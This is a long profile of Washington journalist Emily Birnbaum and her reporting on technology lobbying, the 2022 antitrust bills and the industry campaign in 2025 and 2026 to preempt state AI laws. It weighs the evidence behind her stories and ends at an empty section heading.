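# Emily Birnbaum: reporting on technology lobbying and AI policy in Washington

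## Who is Emily Birnbaum, and what did they cover before taking up lobbying?

Emily Birnbaum is an American journalist who reports from Washington for Bloomberg News. They joined in July 2022 to cover lobbying by technology companies, which they had already covered for 15 months at Politico. Before Politico, Birnbaum wrote about technology policy more broadly, first at The Hill and then at Protocol, a technology news site that has since closed. Their 2025 and 2026 stories on AI legislation and the AI industry's political influence grew out of their lobbying coverage.

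Birnbaum earned a bachelor's degree in English and sociology from Kenyon College in Ohio and was a news editor of its student newspaper, the Kenyon Collegian. Talking Biz News, a site that follows hiring in business journalism, also lists three internships. Two were in communications, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a foreign policy think tank, and at Becky's Fund, a charity that works against domestic violence. The third was in editorial, at Hola Cultura, which covers Latino arts and culture in Washington. Birnbaum also attended the Politico Journalism Institute, a training program for students, and later worked at Politico.

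### Technology policy at The Hill

The Hill is a Washington news outlet that has covered Congress since 1994. Its *Who We Are* describes its territory as the place where politics and business meet, and lists lobbying alongside Congress, the administration and campaigns. By February 2019, Birnbaum was one of two reporters on its technology team, according to the masthead of *Hillicon Valley*, The Hill's newsletter on technology and cybersecurity. The other was Harper Neidig, and two more reporters covered cybersecurity. The newsletter printed all four names at the top but left individual items unsigned, so an item is evidence of what the team was following that week, but not of whether Birnbaum wrote it.

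A policy reporter follows a subject through every part of government that can act on it, and The Hill's newsletter for May 22, 2019 gives a fair idea of the range. It led with a House hearing on facial recognition. It also covered a federal judge's ruling that the chipmaker Qualcomm had broken antitrust law in how it licensed its patents, and a report that Justice Department staff wanted to sue to block T-Mobile's $26 billion merger with Sprint. Other items were the Trump administration's 90-day delay of its ban on dealings with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, and a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, that would let people opt out of online tracking and fine companies up to $1,000 per person for willfully ignoring them.

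The item on Hawley's bill is typical of policy reporting, in which companies and pressure groups appear mainly as commentators on a proposal. Gabriel Weinberg, who ran the privacy-oriented search engine DuckDuckGo, saw pressure to pass something that year. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had pushed for the same idea in 2011, was still reading the text and would not comment. A lobbying reporter would ask who had hired whom to work on the bill, what they were paying, and what they wanted changed. The word "lobbying" comes up once in that day's newsletter, in an item about Ireland's data protection regulator. The regulator had opened an inquiry into Google's advertising system after Brave, the maker of a rival web browser, lobbied it and handed over evidence.

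AI came into this work mostly through facial recognition, software that learns from large numbers of photographs to match a face to a name. In April 2019 The Hill reported alarm over the Department of Homeland Security's scanning of faces at airports. The stated subject of the May 22 hearing, the House Oversight Committee's *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)* (2019), was the technology's effect on civil rights and liberties. Jim Jordan of Ohio, the committee's senior Republican, called the technology "virtually unregulated" and called for a "time out". Several members wanted a complete moratorium until Congress had dealt with the threat to constitutional rights. Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, thought progressives and conservatives could work together on the issue.

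A week before the hearing, San Francisco had become the first city to bar its own agencies, including the police, from using the technology. Oakland, California, and Somerville, Massachusetts, were considering the same step. Birnbaum's later work on AI also describes cities and states acting while Congress talks, though the meaning of "moratorium" changed. In 2019 it meant a halt to the use of a technology, but in the congressional fight of 2025 it meant a halt to the enforcement of state AI laws, a case of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

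The committee met on the subject again on June 4. A representative of the Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress, told members that the FBI could run facial recognition searches on about 640 million photographs, a figure The Hill put in its headline. The office had earlier recommended changes to how the FBI used such systems. Five of those recommendations were still open, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Oversight Committee Held Bipartisan Hearing on Federal Agencies’ Use of Facial Recognition* (2019), and the auditors did not think the FBI had responded adequately. That finding is specific and rather damaging, but it concerns record-keeping and oversight more than AI. Facial recognition is a form of AI, but members argued about surveillance, and the newsletter's account of the May hearing never uses the words "artificial intelligence".

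The coverage of deepfakes was directly about AI. Deepfakes are video or audio recordings made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they never did. In May 2019 The Hill reported that experts were studying the 2020 presidential candidates in order to counter fakes of them. A House hearing on the threat followed in June. An April item in The Hill, about a study that found discrimination in Facebook's advertising, was only partly about AI. Researchers would classify the problem as algorithmic bias, the tendency of automated systems to treat groups of people differently, but in Washington it was as much a story about Facebook.

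Much of the spring's news was about Facebook. The company told investors to expect a fine of $3 billion to $5 billion from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and antitrust agency, over its handling of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. In May, one of Facebook's founders called for the government to break the company up. In June, the edition of the newsletter that covered the deepfake hearing also included a report by The Hill that technology companies were turning to K Street, shorthand for Washington's lobbying industry, as the antitrust fight grew. Less than two years later, Birnbaum was covering technology lobbying full-time.

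### A year at Protocol

Between jobs at The Hill and Politico, Birnbaum covered technology policy for Protocol from the spring of 2020 to the spring of 2021, a period that short biographies sometimes omit. Robert Allbritton, then the owner of Politico, started Protocol in February 2020 to give people in the technology industry the kind of detailed daily news that Politico gave people in politics. It shut down in late 2022.

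Protocol also covered technology outside Washington, including in China. *I helped build ByteDance's censorship machine*, for instance, is an account that a former employee of TikTok's parent company gave under a pseudonym to the reporter Shen Lu. Birnbaum covered policy during a busy year, when the Justice Department sued Google for monopolization in October 2020 and the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook that December.

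The law politicians argued about most was Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. If someone libels a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the person who wrote the post but generally cannot sue Facebook. Section 230 also protects platforms that remove material in good faith. It does not protect anyone from federal criminal law or copyright claims. Many Democrats thought the law let platforms ignore dangerous material, and many Republicans thought it let them silence conservatives, so both parties wanted to change it but could not agree how. President Trump signed an executive order against it in May 2020. In December he vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode the veto.

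AI was a smaller part of federal policy at the time, but the people who would expand its role were joining the government. The Biden administration, which took office in January 2021, brought the social scientist Alondra Nelson into the White House science office as its first principal deputy director for science and society. Nelson later led the work on the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Alondra Nelson*. By the time the White House published it in October 2022, Birnbaum had changed jobs twice.

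### The move to lobbying

Politico announced the first of those moves at the end of March 2021. Roush (2021), in *Politico hires Protocol’s Birnbaum*, reported that Birnbaum would start on April 5 and cover technology lobbying. Birnbaum described the job on Twitter as a chance to "laser-focus" on how some of the world's largest companies were "trying to get their way in Washington". The beat is narrower than technology policy and in one respect harder to cover. Hearings and court rulings are public, but companies do most of their lobbying in private meetings, so a reporter has to rely on documents and on people willing to talk.

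Disclosure reports are the main written record of lobbying. A 1995 law requires a company with its own lobbyists to register with Congress and report each quarter what it spent on lobbying the federal government. An outside lobbying firm files a separate report for each client, stating what the client paid. Both kinds of report list the lobbyists, the issues or bills they worked on, and the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted.

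Lobbying reports leave out a lot that a reader would want to know. Filers round the money to the nearest $10,000 and give one total for all issues, so a report doesn't show what a company spent on a single bill. They don't have to name the senator or official they met, or say whether they supported the bill. The reports also exclude most spending on advertising, public campaigns and friendly research. A filing can show that a company lobbied on a bill between April and June, and roughly how large its whole operation was. Finding out what the company asked for requires another source, such as a leaked draft, an email released under a public records law, or a congressional aide who was in the room.

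Companies also work through trade associations, which they fund to speak for their industry before lawmakers, regulators and courts. An association can say things that a member would rather not say under its own name, and it does not have to publish what each member pays. New associations form whenever interests shift. Fortune's *Emily Birnbaum* lists an April 2025 Bloomberg story, republished by Fortune, about one that Meta and several app makers had set up to take on Apple and Google.

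Election money follows different rules. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to influence elections, as long as it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs emerged from court decisions in 2010. They report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own backers secret, in which case the filings don't show where the money originally came from. Reporters on this beat have reason to read lobbying and election filings together, because a company that lobbies a member of Congress in March may be paying for advertisements in that member's district in October.

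Birnbaum stayed at Politico for 15 months. Bloomberg News then hired them for the same beat, starting July 11, 2022 (Roush, 2022, *Bloomberg hires Birnbaum to cover tech lobbying and influence*). Their work there has since extended well beyond technology. In January 2024, Birnbaum wrote about Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire living in Wyoming whom the American right had cast as a successor to George Soros, and in March 2025 they co-wrote a story about the Social Security Administration's website crashes.

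In October 2025, Bloomberg Government, a Bloomberg service for people who work on federal policy, still listed Birnbaum under Bloomberg News. Most of the stories on the page were about the government shutdown. Two of them covered the interest groups behind it: insurers spending heavily to save the credits at the center of the dispute, and anti-tax groups with funding from the industrialist Charles Koch that were hardening the Republican position. Another reported that President Trump was raising money for a White House ballroom from allies in cryptocurrency and technology. Birnbaum had a byline on Bloomberg's February 2026 story about the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Bloomberg News is their most recent known employer.

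## How have they reported on technology companies' lobbying?

Birnbaum's lobbying stories combine disclosure reports and campaign finance records with interviews and, occasionally, leaked internal documents. Former employees, congressional aides and lobbyists can often explain the reasons for a payment, though many have a stake in the answer and ask reporters not to name them.

### Trade associations from the inside

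The Internet Association, founded in 2012, once represented Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and dozens of smaller companies in Washington. In July 2021, Birnbaum reported in Politico that it was losing staff and influence. *Internet Association in disarray* (Williams, 2021) summarized the reasons as unhappiness with the group's leaders and disagreement within the industry over which policies to support.

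The association's weakness was already fairly well known. That January, Axios' *The fractured tech lobby's uphill battles* (2021) had compared its 2019 dues, a little over $9 million, with the $63 million that the cable industry's association collected. A congressional aide told Axios that anyone who really wanted something done called the companies directly. Birnbaum's story connected the decline to a wider breakup of the industry's lobbying into factions.

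Disclosure filings would not have revealed any of this. A registration by Monument Advocacy, a firm that lobbied for the association, lists the client's name and address and describes the firm's business as "government affairs and strategic consulting services". A reporter had to talk to the association's staff or funders to learn that it was falling apart.

On December 14 Birnbaum reported that the Internet Association would close. That was the night before the official announcement, according to Techdirt's *The Internet Industry's Most High Profile, But Least Successful, Trade Group Dissolves* (2021). Axios' *Internet Association, once a top tech lobby, to fold* (2021) also credited Politico with the first report, though Axios had broken the news of Microsoft's departure, which made the closure imminent.

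The board's vote confirmed the scoop within a day, but the reason for the closure is harder to confirm. In a 2021 radio interview, Marketplace's *Is Big Tech too big to work together?*, Birnbaum attributed the closure to antitrust. Small companies wanted to take on Google, which was fighting antitrust cases around the world, and the association could not speak for both. Microsoft and a couple of others then pulled their funding, and the biggest spenders would not make up the shortfall. That account fits the timing, but members had other complaints too, including the leadership problems Birnbaum had reported in July.

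Birnbaum also told Marketplace that large companies pay for such groups because smaller members can be their "more sympathetic face". Her September 2022 Bloomberg story examined one such group, the App Association, which presents itself as a voice for app developers. The group said Apple supplied more than half of its roughly $9 million in funding, but former employees told Birnbaum that the real share was higher.

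The App Association's admission establishes that Apple provides most of its money, even if the lower figure is correct, but it doesn't establish the exact share. The funding doesn't prove that Apple dictated the group's positions, because some developers may honestly prefer Apple's rules. But it gives lawmakers a good reason to ask whose views the group is presenting when it testifies on behalf of small businesses.

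### Facebook's internal documents

In October 2021, Birnbaum wrote a Politico story about Facebook's policy office, which lobbied governments and also had a say in what the company did about users' posts. She used internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had provided to 17 American news organizations that year. Employees had complained for years that the office was deeply involved in decisions about posts and products, according to a summary of the story by the Benton Institute, which tracks communications policy.

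Joel Kaplan, a former George W. Bush administration official, ran the office. In a December 2020 presentation, a Facebook data scientist wrote that its advice "regularly protects powerful constituencies" and that the office commonly vetoed launches that would hurt politically sensitive figures. Another 2020 document described Kaplan's team intervening to protect the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and the website Breitbart from penalties under Facebook's misinformation rules. Business Insider's *A 'lobbyist who has to make the president happy'* (2021) took its title from a former employee's remark to Politico about the head of content policy, who reported to such a lobbyist.

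Documents like these are good evidence of what employees saw and believed, because the employees were writing for colleagues and not for a reporter. They are weaker evidence of motive, because a data scientist could watch the policy office block a launch without knowing whether the reason was political or someone had a better objection. The leak was also one former employee's collection, so it may not be typical of the company's files.

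Facebook spokesperson Corey Chambliss said that the policy office was one of many groups the company consulted and that no team's opinion counted for more than another's. He was disputing how much influence the lobbyists had, not that they took part. Twitter, by contrast, kept its lobbyists apart from the staff who moderated posts, and at Google the two teams answered to different executives.

### Counting departures, donations and meetings

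Birnbaum has also compiled information where no official record existed. In October 2021, Birnbaum and a Politico colleague reviewed recent departures from Congress and found that more than a dozen senior Democratic aides on technology and telecommunications had left that year, many of them to lobby, according to AllSides' *Big tech sweeps up Hill staffers* (2021). The new employers included Facebook and Apple, but also Verizon, the cable company Charter and the National Association of Broadcasters, so "big tech" in the headline was a loose description.

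April Jones, who handled technology for Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, left to join Apple's government affairs team on the same day that Klobuchar complained at a hearing that the industry had lobbyists "around every single corner of this building". The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Democratic Staffers Are Fleeing The Hill To Work For Big Tech* highlighted that coincidence from the Politico story. John Branscome, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democratic technology aide, went to Facebook, and Branscome's deputy went to Verizon.

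Anyone can check moves like these, which show that the companies were hiring people who knew the committees from the inside, but not that a bill changed as a result. A dozen departures might also be normal in a year when private employers were hiring, and Representative Mike Doyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat who chaired a House technology subcommittee, blamed low congressional pay. The longer trend is clearer, as Brookings, a Washington think tank, reported that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were working with about 320 lobbyists in 2021, up from 189 ten years earlier.

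Campaign donations are better documented. Companies cannot give their own money to federal candidates, but they can run political action committees that collect donations from employees. A 2023 report by Comcast, for example, lists $2,500 from its committee to Representative Bill Foster's campaign on December 18. With enough of these entries, a reporter can check whether a company kept its promises.

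In December 2022, Bloomberg published a story by Birnbaum about donations to Republicans who had disputed the 2020 election. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, many companies said they would stop giving to such politicians. Comcast had resumed by the end of 2021 and gave $365,500 in all, the second-highest total among technology and telecom firms. It did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. TheWrap's *Comcast Is a Media Outlier After Contributing $360,000 to Election Deniers* cites a count of $356,500 from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money. The $9,000 difference could come from a different list of candidates or from swapped digits.

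The payments are not in doubt, but a list of donations doesn't show why telecom companies made them, and Bloomberg and Techdirt gave different reasons. Bloomberg wrote that the companies wanted government help to extend broadband and needed good relations with newly powerful Republicans. Techdirt's *AT&T, Comcast, Quickly Returned To Being The Top Corporate Funders* called this naive. It argued that Washington had already assigned most of the broadband money and that the companies' real aim was to keep the Federal Communications Commission deadlocked.

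Barinka, Birnbaum and Huang (2022) reported in *TikTok Steers Its Charm Offensive Around Critics* that TikTok's executives and lobbyists had engaged with 130 congressional offices since June. This is the best figure for TikTok's lobbying, but it came from the company and included emails and conversations at events as well as meetings and phone calls, so some of the contacts may have been slight. People inside the company, speaking anonymously, also said that the chief executive, Shouzi Chew, had warned staff about how little Washington trusted them, an admission that is believable partly because it did not help the company.

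### The campaign against the 2022 antitrust bills

Birnbaum's most detailed reporting on lobbying concerns two bills that grew out of an 18-month House investigation of the technology giants. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have barred the largest platforms from favoring their own products over those of businesses that depend on the platforms. It could have affected how Google Maps was designed, how Apple Music appeared on iPhones and how prominently Amazon displayed its own-brand goods. The Open App Markets Act, aimed only at Apple and Google, would have required them to allow apps from outside their stores and let developers use other payment systems.

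Klobuchar and Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, co-sponsored both bills. In early 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the broader bill by 16 votes to 6 and the app store bill by 20 to 2. Neither reached a vote of the full Senate.

In September 2022, Edgerton and Birnbaum, with help from their colleague Leah Nylen, calculated in *Big tech spent $95 million trying to kill Congress’ most aggressive oversight* that Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since 2021. Birnbaum's longer account of the antitrust fight, published in the Los Angeles Times as *How big tech defeated the biggest antitrust push in decades* (2022), put the spending at more than $100 million over two years.

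The total most likely rose because it included another quarter of reports. In early September the latest quarterly reports ran to the end of June, so the $95 million covered six quarters, or about $16 million a quarter. Companies filed their reports for July to September in October. Another quarter at the same pace would bring the total to about $111 million, which fits "more than $100 million".

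The headline on the September story overstated how much the companies spent to kill a single bill, putting it at $95 million. Lobbying totals cover every issue, and this one began months before House members introduced the bill in June 2021. Brookings put the four companies' own lobbying at over $53 million in 2020. At that rate, they would have spent about $80 million over the next 18 months even without the bill, and the $95 million also included their trade groups. The House investigation was under way in 2020, so that year isn't a perfect baseline, but the companies and their trade groups would probably have spent most of the money anyway.

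Advertising is a better measure of the campaign, because the ads named the legislation. *Big Tech Has Spent $36 Million on Ads to Torpedo Antitrust Bill*, an early count on the website of the trade group NetChoice, attributed more than $23 million to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents the major companies. Bloomberg's estimate had passed $120 million by November, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. In December, Birnbaum reported $130 million, a figure from the advertising tracker AdImpact. Supporters of the bills spent $2 million on ads, so their opponents outspent them 65 to 1.

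The December account also compared the $100 million in lobbying favorably with what "high-spending industries such as pharmaceuticals and defense" spent. The comparison may be true of individual companies, but it can't be right for whole industries, since makers of drugs and health products spent more than $350 million on lobbying in 2021 alone.

### Did the money defeat the bills?

For the December account, Birnbaum drew on 45 interviews with lawmakers, aides, lobbyists, experts and advocates. The opening calls the bills the victim of "an epic lobbying campaign", which looks too simple given the other causes the account lists later: partisan gridlock, hostility among lawmakers, bigger priorities, inaction by the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and a sense that Klobuchar would not compromise.

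The interviews show some of the ways lobbying reached senators. Apple's Tim Cook and Google's Sundar Pichai met members of the Judiciary Committee in person. Amazon and a nonprofit with technology funding brought small-business owners to Washington, a tactic Birnbaum had described to Marketplace a year earlier. Starting in February, Democrats including Chris Coons of Delaware suggested changes on privacy and cybersecurity, many of which the companies had raised first. Klobuchar's office said it made more than 150 changes, but the senators found the office unwilling to make significant ones.

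Advertising is the tactic most likely to have mattered. The companies and their allies aimed it mainly at swing states, including New Hampshire and Arizona, whose Democratic senators Maggie Hassan and Mark Kelly faced re-election that year. Both urged the leadership to put off the bills until after the elections. Delay was likely to kill the bills, because they would expire at the end of that Congress and Republican leaders in the House did not intend to revive them. Still, a senator in a tight race might have wanted to avoid a divisive vote even without the ads.

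The companies hadn't created the dispute over online speech, though they could make use of it. That spring, a group of internet law academics, some of whom had received money from Google, warned that the bill could hamper platforms in removing misinformation and hate speech. Four Democratic senators asked Klobuchar for new language, but Republicans would have withdrawn their support if she had added it. The parties had already split the same way over Section 230.

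Nobody knows how many votes the bills had, because Schumer never held a vote on them. A bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Grassley counted 20 Republicans in favor, and if they had all held, the bill could have lost ten of the 50 senators in the Democratic caucus and still advanced. But Republicans were withdrawing their support. John Kennedy of Louisiana told allies he was out after clashing with Klobuchar in committee, and complained to Birnbaum of attempts to "force feed" senators. Schumer told donors in July that the bills didn't have the votes, but the sponsors insisted that they did.

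Public Citizen, which supported the legislation, was sure that the ads had blunted its momentum. The industry answered that the bill lacked support on its merits. "If supporters of this bill had enough votes, it wouldn't be a bill," CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told Edgerton and Birnbaum. Addressing the size of the campaign, he called the bill "one of the most radical policy proposals" for regulating a leading part of the economy. The companies argued that it would weaken privacy, threaten national security and make popular products worse. The companies' replies came largely through trade groups, and the December account quotes no spokesperson for any of the four.

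Lobbying money doesn't reliably stop legislation. The same Congress passed three narrower antitrust measures that gave regulators more resources. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, spent a record $8.7 million on federal lobbying in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Vote Tests Social Media Giant’s Capitol Hill Clout* (2024). Within weeks of that report, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned. Unlike the antitrust sponsors, TikTok's opponents had a national security case that both parties accepted. The 2022 campaign probably helped delay the antitrust bills until the session ended, but those bills already had serious problems, and the evidence doesn't show that they would have passed without it.

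In December 2021 Birnbaum told Marketplace that the big companies were spending more but were "less effective", and that smaller rivals could win if they planned well. The smaller companies did organize, meeting every Friday to plan strategy, but the big companies put their rivalries aside and beat them.

### New alliances and other industries

In April 2025 Birnbaum reported that Meta, which had fought the antitrust bills alongside Apple and Google, was backing a new Washington lobbying group of app makers against those two companies. Meta has no phone operating system or app store to protect, so its interests on app store rules are closer to those of other app makers. Fortune (2026) counted $20 million in lobbying by 11 technology companies in the first three months of 2026, including two newer entrants, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI.

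By then Birnbaum was also covering institutions and interest groups with little connection to technology. Fortune republished an April 2023 Bloomberg story that Birnbaum wrote with Greg Stohr on the Supreme Court's weak ethics standards. Birnbaum wrote the Social Security story with Gregory Korte. In September 2025 Birnbaum and Steven T. Dennis reported Senator Ted Cruz's criticism of the Federal Communications Commission's chairman over pressure to take the comedian Jimmy Kimmel off the air.

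During the government shutdown that October, Birnbaum covered both sides of the standoff. Bloomberg Government lists the stories on insurers' spending and Koch-funded groups, as well as one on how progressives worked to keep Democrats united. As with the technology companies in 2022, the insurers' large spending does not by itself establish a link to the political outcome.

President Trump's fundraising for a White House ballroom, which Birnbaum covered the same month, was harder to trace because Federal Election Commission records don't cover gifts to a building project, which are not campaign contributions. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats wrote to the companies to ask about donations. Microsoft answered that a fundraiser had approached it, and Amazon said it had been in touch with the fundraising group since August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia Answer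 Warren’s Ballroom Donations Query* (2026). Warren's office pointed out that the companies had antitrust matters before the Trump administration at the time.

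## What has their reporting on AI policy found?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Birnbaum had been covering technology lobbying at Bloomberg for four months. AI developers had little presence in Washington then, and it grew slowly at first. OpenAI disclosed $340,000 in federal lobbying for the first quarter of 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024). That was less than a sixth of ByteDance's quarterly average the year before. In 2025, Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, so AI became a large part of the beat, but the beat still covered mostly the same companies.

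No AI story from 2023 or 2024 has a confirmed Birnbaum byline. Oma Seddiq, who later became Birnbaum's most frequent co-author on AI, wrote *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, a preview of the first of the forums at which senators questioned technology executives about AI. The earliest confirmed AI story from Birnbaum's Bloomberg years is one the two wrote together in June 2025.

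### The moratorium on state AI laws

By June 2025, the House had passed a version of President Trump's tax bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's draft had a similar provision. On June 25, Birnbaum and Seddiq described the campaign to keep that provision in the Senate's draft in Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025).

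With no federal AI law, states had passed dozens of their own, including limits on deepfakes, protections for artists and bans on algorithmic discrimination. Public Citizen estimated that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 laws, a broad count that included rules on self-driving cars. According to *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, in the AI newsletter Obsolete, Congress had almost never overridden state laws without replacing them. When it overrode state laws on food labeling in 1990 and trucking in 1994, it set national rules in their place.

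The Senate draft was milder in form because it tied the pause to $500 million in new broadband funding, so a state could in principle turn down the money and keep its laws. On the day the story ran, Senator Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, released a revision that let states pass "tech-neutral laws" affecting AI, such as general consumer protection rules.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense technology company Anduril, urged Republicans on X to keep the provision. Marc Andreessen, who heads the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, shared posts in favor of it, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also supported it publicly. Industry lobbyists were at the Capitol that week too. As in the antitrust fight of 2022, the companies mostly let trade associations speak for them, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, a technology and telecom group. Microsoft was an exception,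 with its head of US government affairs, Fred Humphries, warning of 50 states with "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security".

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called the moratorium the "correct small government position". Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office, spoke of "significant downsides" to a patchwork of state rules. A spokesperson for that office said it had "not been involved" in conversations about the bill, though an official can support a provision without negotiating it.

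The opponents included the Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, and officials in all 50 states, including Republican attorneys general. Senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley had vowed to strip the provision from the bill. Blackburn wanted to protect a state law against AI's unauthorized use of musicians' work. Rick Scott of Florida said Congress had to let states "innovate", and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought a ten-year freeze "might be a little long".

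Those four senators mattered because Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats were united against the tax bill. Republicans could lose three votes and still pass the bill with the vice president's tie-breaking vote. A senator could dislike the moratorium and still vote for the tax cuts, so reservations about it didn't endanger the whole bill. But Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, was planning an amendment to remove the moratorium. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus and four Republicans voted for the amendment, it would pass 51 to 49. However, a shorter ban might have met Johnson's objection.

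The provision's backers shortened it to five years, and Blackburn briefly supported a compromise. Blackburn then renounced it, arguing that Congress should first pass its own online protections for children and privacy, according to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed.

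Birnbaum and Seddiq had called the provision's inclusion "a stunning demonstration" of AI leaders' influence. It did show that the industry could persuade the White House and the Republican leadership, but that wasn't enough to win over the Senate. They had acknowledged that the provision might fail, and predicted that the industry's influence would still shape Trump's executive actions and possibly later legislation. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told them not to expect the idea to disappear. Almost all the story's evidence is on the record, in public posts, statements and interviews with named senators, so it is easy to check against what happened next.

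### The defense bill and the executive order

The industry tried again within months to block state AI rules. In August, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress. On November 20, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) described an effort by Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, to put preemption into the annual defense bill. It isn't clear whether Birnbaum worked on either story.

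On December 2, Birnbaum and Sheehey reported on how that effort ended in *Tech industry drive to block state AI laws hits wall in Congress*. Scalise had conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, which lawmakers on both chambers' defense committees had resisted. Unlike the summer's moratorium, some of the proposals would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards, but they still failed. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said both sides were "kind of dug in".

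Nine days later Trump signed an executive order on the subject, which Birnbaum covered with Skylar Woodhouse and Hadriana Lowenkron in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so this one relies on lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. It directs the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. It gives the commerce secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and to set conditions for states to remain eligible for certain broadband funds, much as the Senate's June draft had. It also directs other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants, and two White House advisers to prepare a proposal for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

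The story described the order as the culmination of months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz. Trump said he had consulted many technology leaders and indicated that Apple's Tim Cook was one of them. Alexandra Givens, head of the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, said the order was "designed to chill state-level action". Some of Trump's allies also objected. Steve Bannon, a former adviser, said that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and was now misleading the president, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

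### Andreessen Horowitz's access

On February 10, 2026, Birnbaum and Seddiq published *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*, which called the firm, also known as a16z, a "hidden hand" in AI policy. Citing unnamed current and former aides, they reported that the firm was regularly the "first outside call" White House officials and senior Republican aides made when considering a move that could affect technology companies' AI plans.

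The aides were calling Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist. He had worked in Congress for more than a decade, most recently as deputy staff director of the House Financial Services Committee, according to a16z's *Collin McCune*.

The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted the story as *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump* (2026), in English apparently translated back from Chinese. Double translation usually preserves names and the order of events, but it often changes exact wording and large numbers, so the figures in the repost need a second source.

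A former White House official told Birnbaum and Seddiq that the firm could in effect veto almost any AI proposal. *Marc Andreessen*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, cites the Bloomberg claim but attributes the veto to McCune personally. Either way, this is one unnamed person's opinion, and it can only apply to the administration and its allies, because Congress had rejected what the firm wanted twice in six months. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, replied that only Trump could veto policy and that the administration served only the public interest. McCune also said that Trump alone made the administration's AI policy.

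The account of the defense bill rests on a senior Republican aide, also unnamed. The aide said McCune was the first person outside government whom officials consulted about the plan, and that he supported it and helped coordinate with Sacks, Scalise and Cruz. Bloomberg had already named Sacks and Scalise as leaders of the effort, which makes the aide's version plausible but doesn't confirm what McCune did.

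After the effort failed, the firm helped draft the executive order, according to a person close to the White House. The Revolving Door Project's summary says only that the firm influenced the order's contents. Some circumstantial evidence supports a role. The firm had been promoting the argument that state AI laws violate the "dormant commerce clause", a doctrine under which courts can strike down state laws that unduly burden trade between states, even if Congress hasn't legislated. The order made a similar argument, but other opponents of state regulation could have supplied it, so the resemblance doesn't establish who wrote the order.

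Andreessen Horowitz's personal connections are easier to document. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at the firm for four years, was a senior White House adviser on AI until June 2026. Birnbaum and Seddiq also reported that Andreessen often spoke to Trump by phone, and that the firm was courting moderate Democrats in case their party regained power.

The firm calls its program the "Little Tech Agenda". Perault and McCune (2025), in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, argued that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the development of models. Unnamed sources told Birnbaum and Seddiq that Microsoft and Amazon were more willing to compromise on a federal standard. Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, answered that large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff but startups cannot. Critics replied that the firm also owns stakes in very large companies, including OpenAI and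 Meta, which would benefit from the same light rules.

AI safety groups objected to the substance of the firm's proposals. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes the firm's efforts to weaken state AI laws, said the firm's plan for a federal law did little about the dangers of AI and would make developers disclose only basic facts about their models. Two congressional aides said Republicans were using that plan as a starting point for legislation. Calidas and Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another safety group, spoke on the record, but both were fighting the firm over these laws and had reason to emphasize its power.

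### Checking the figures

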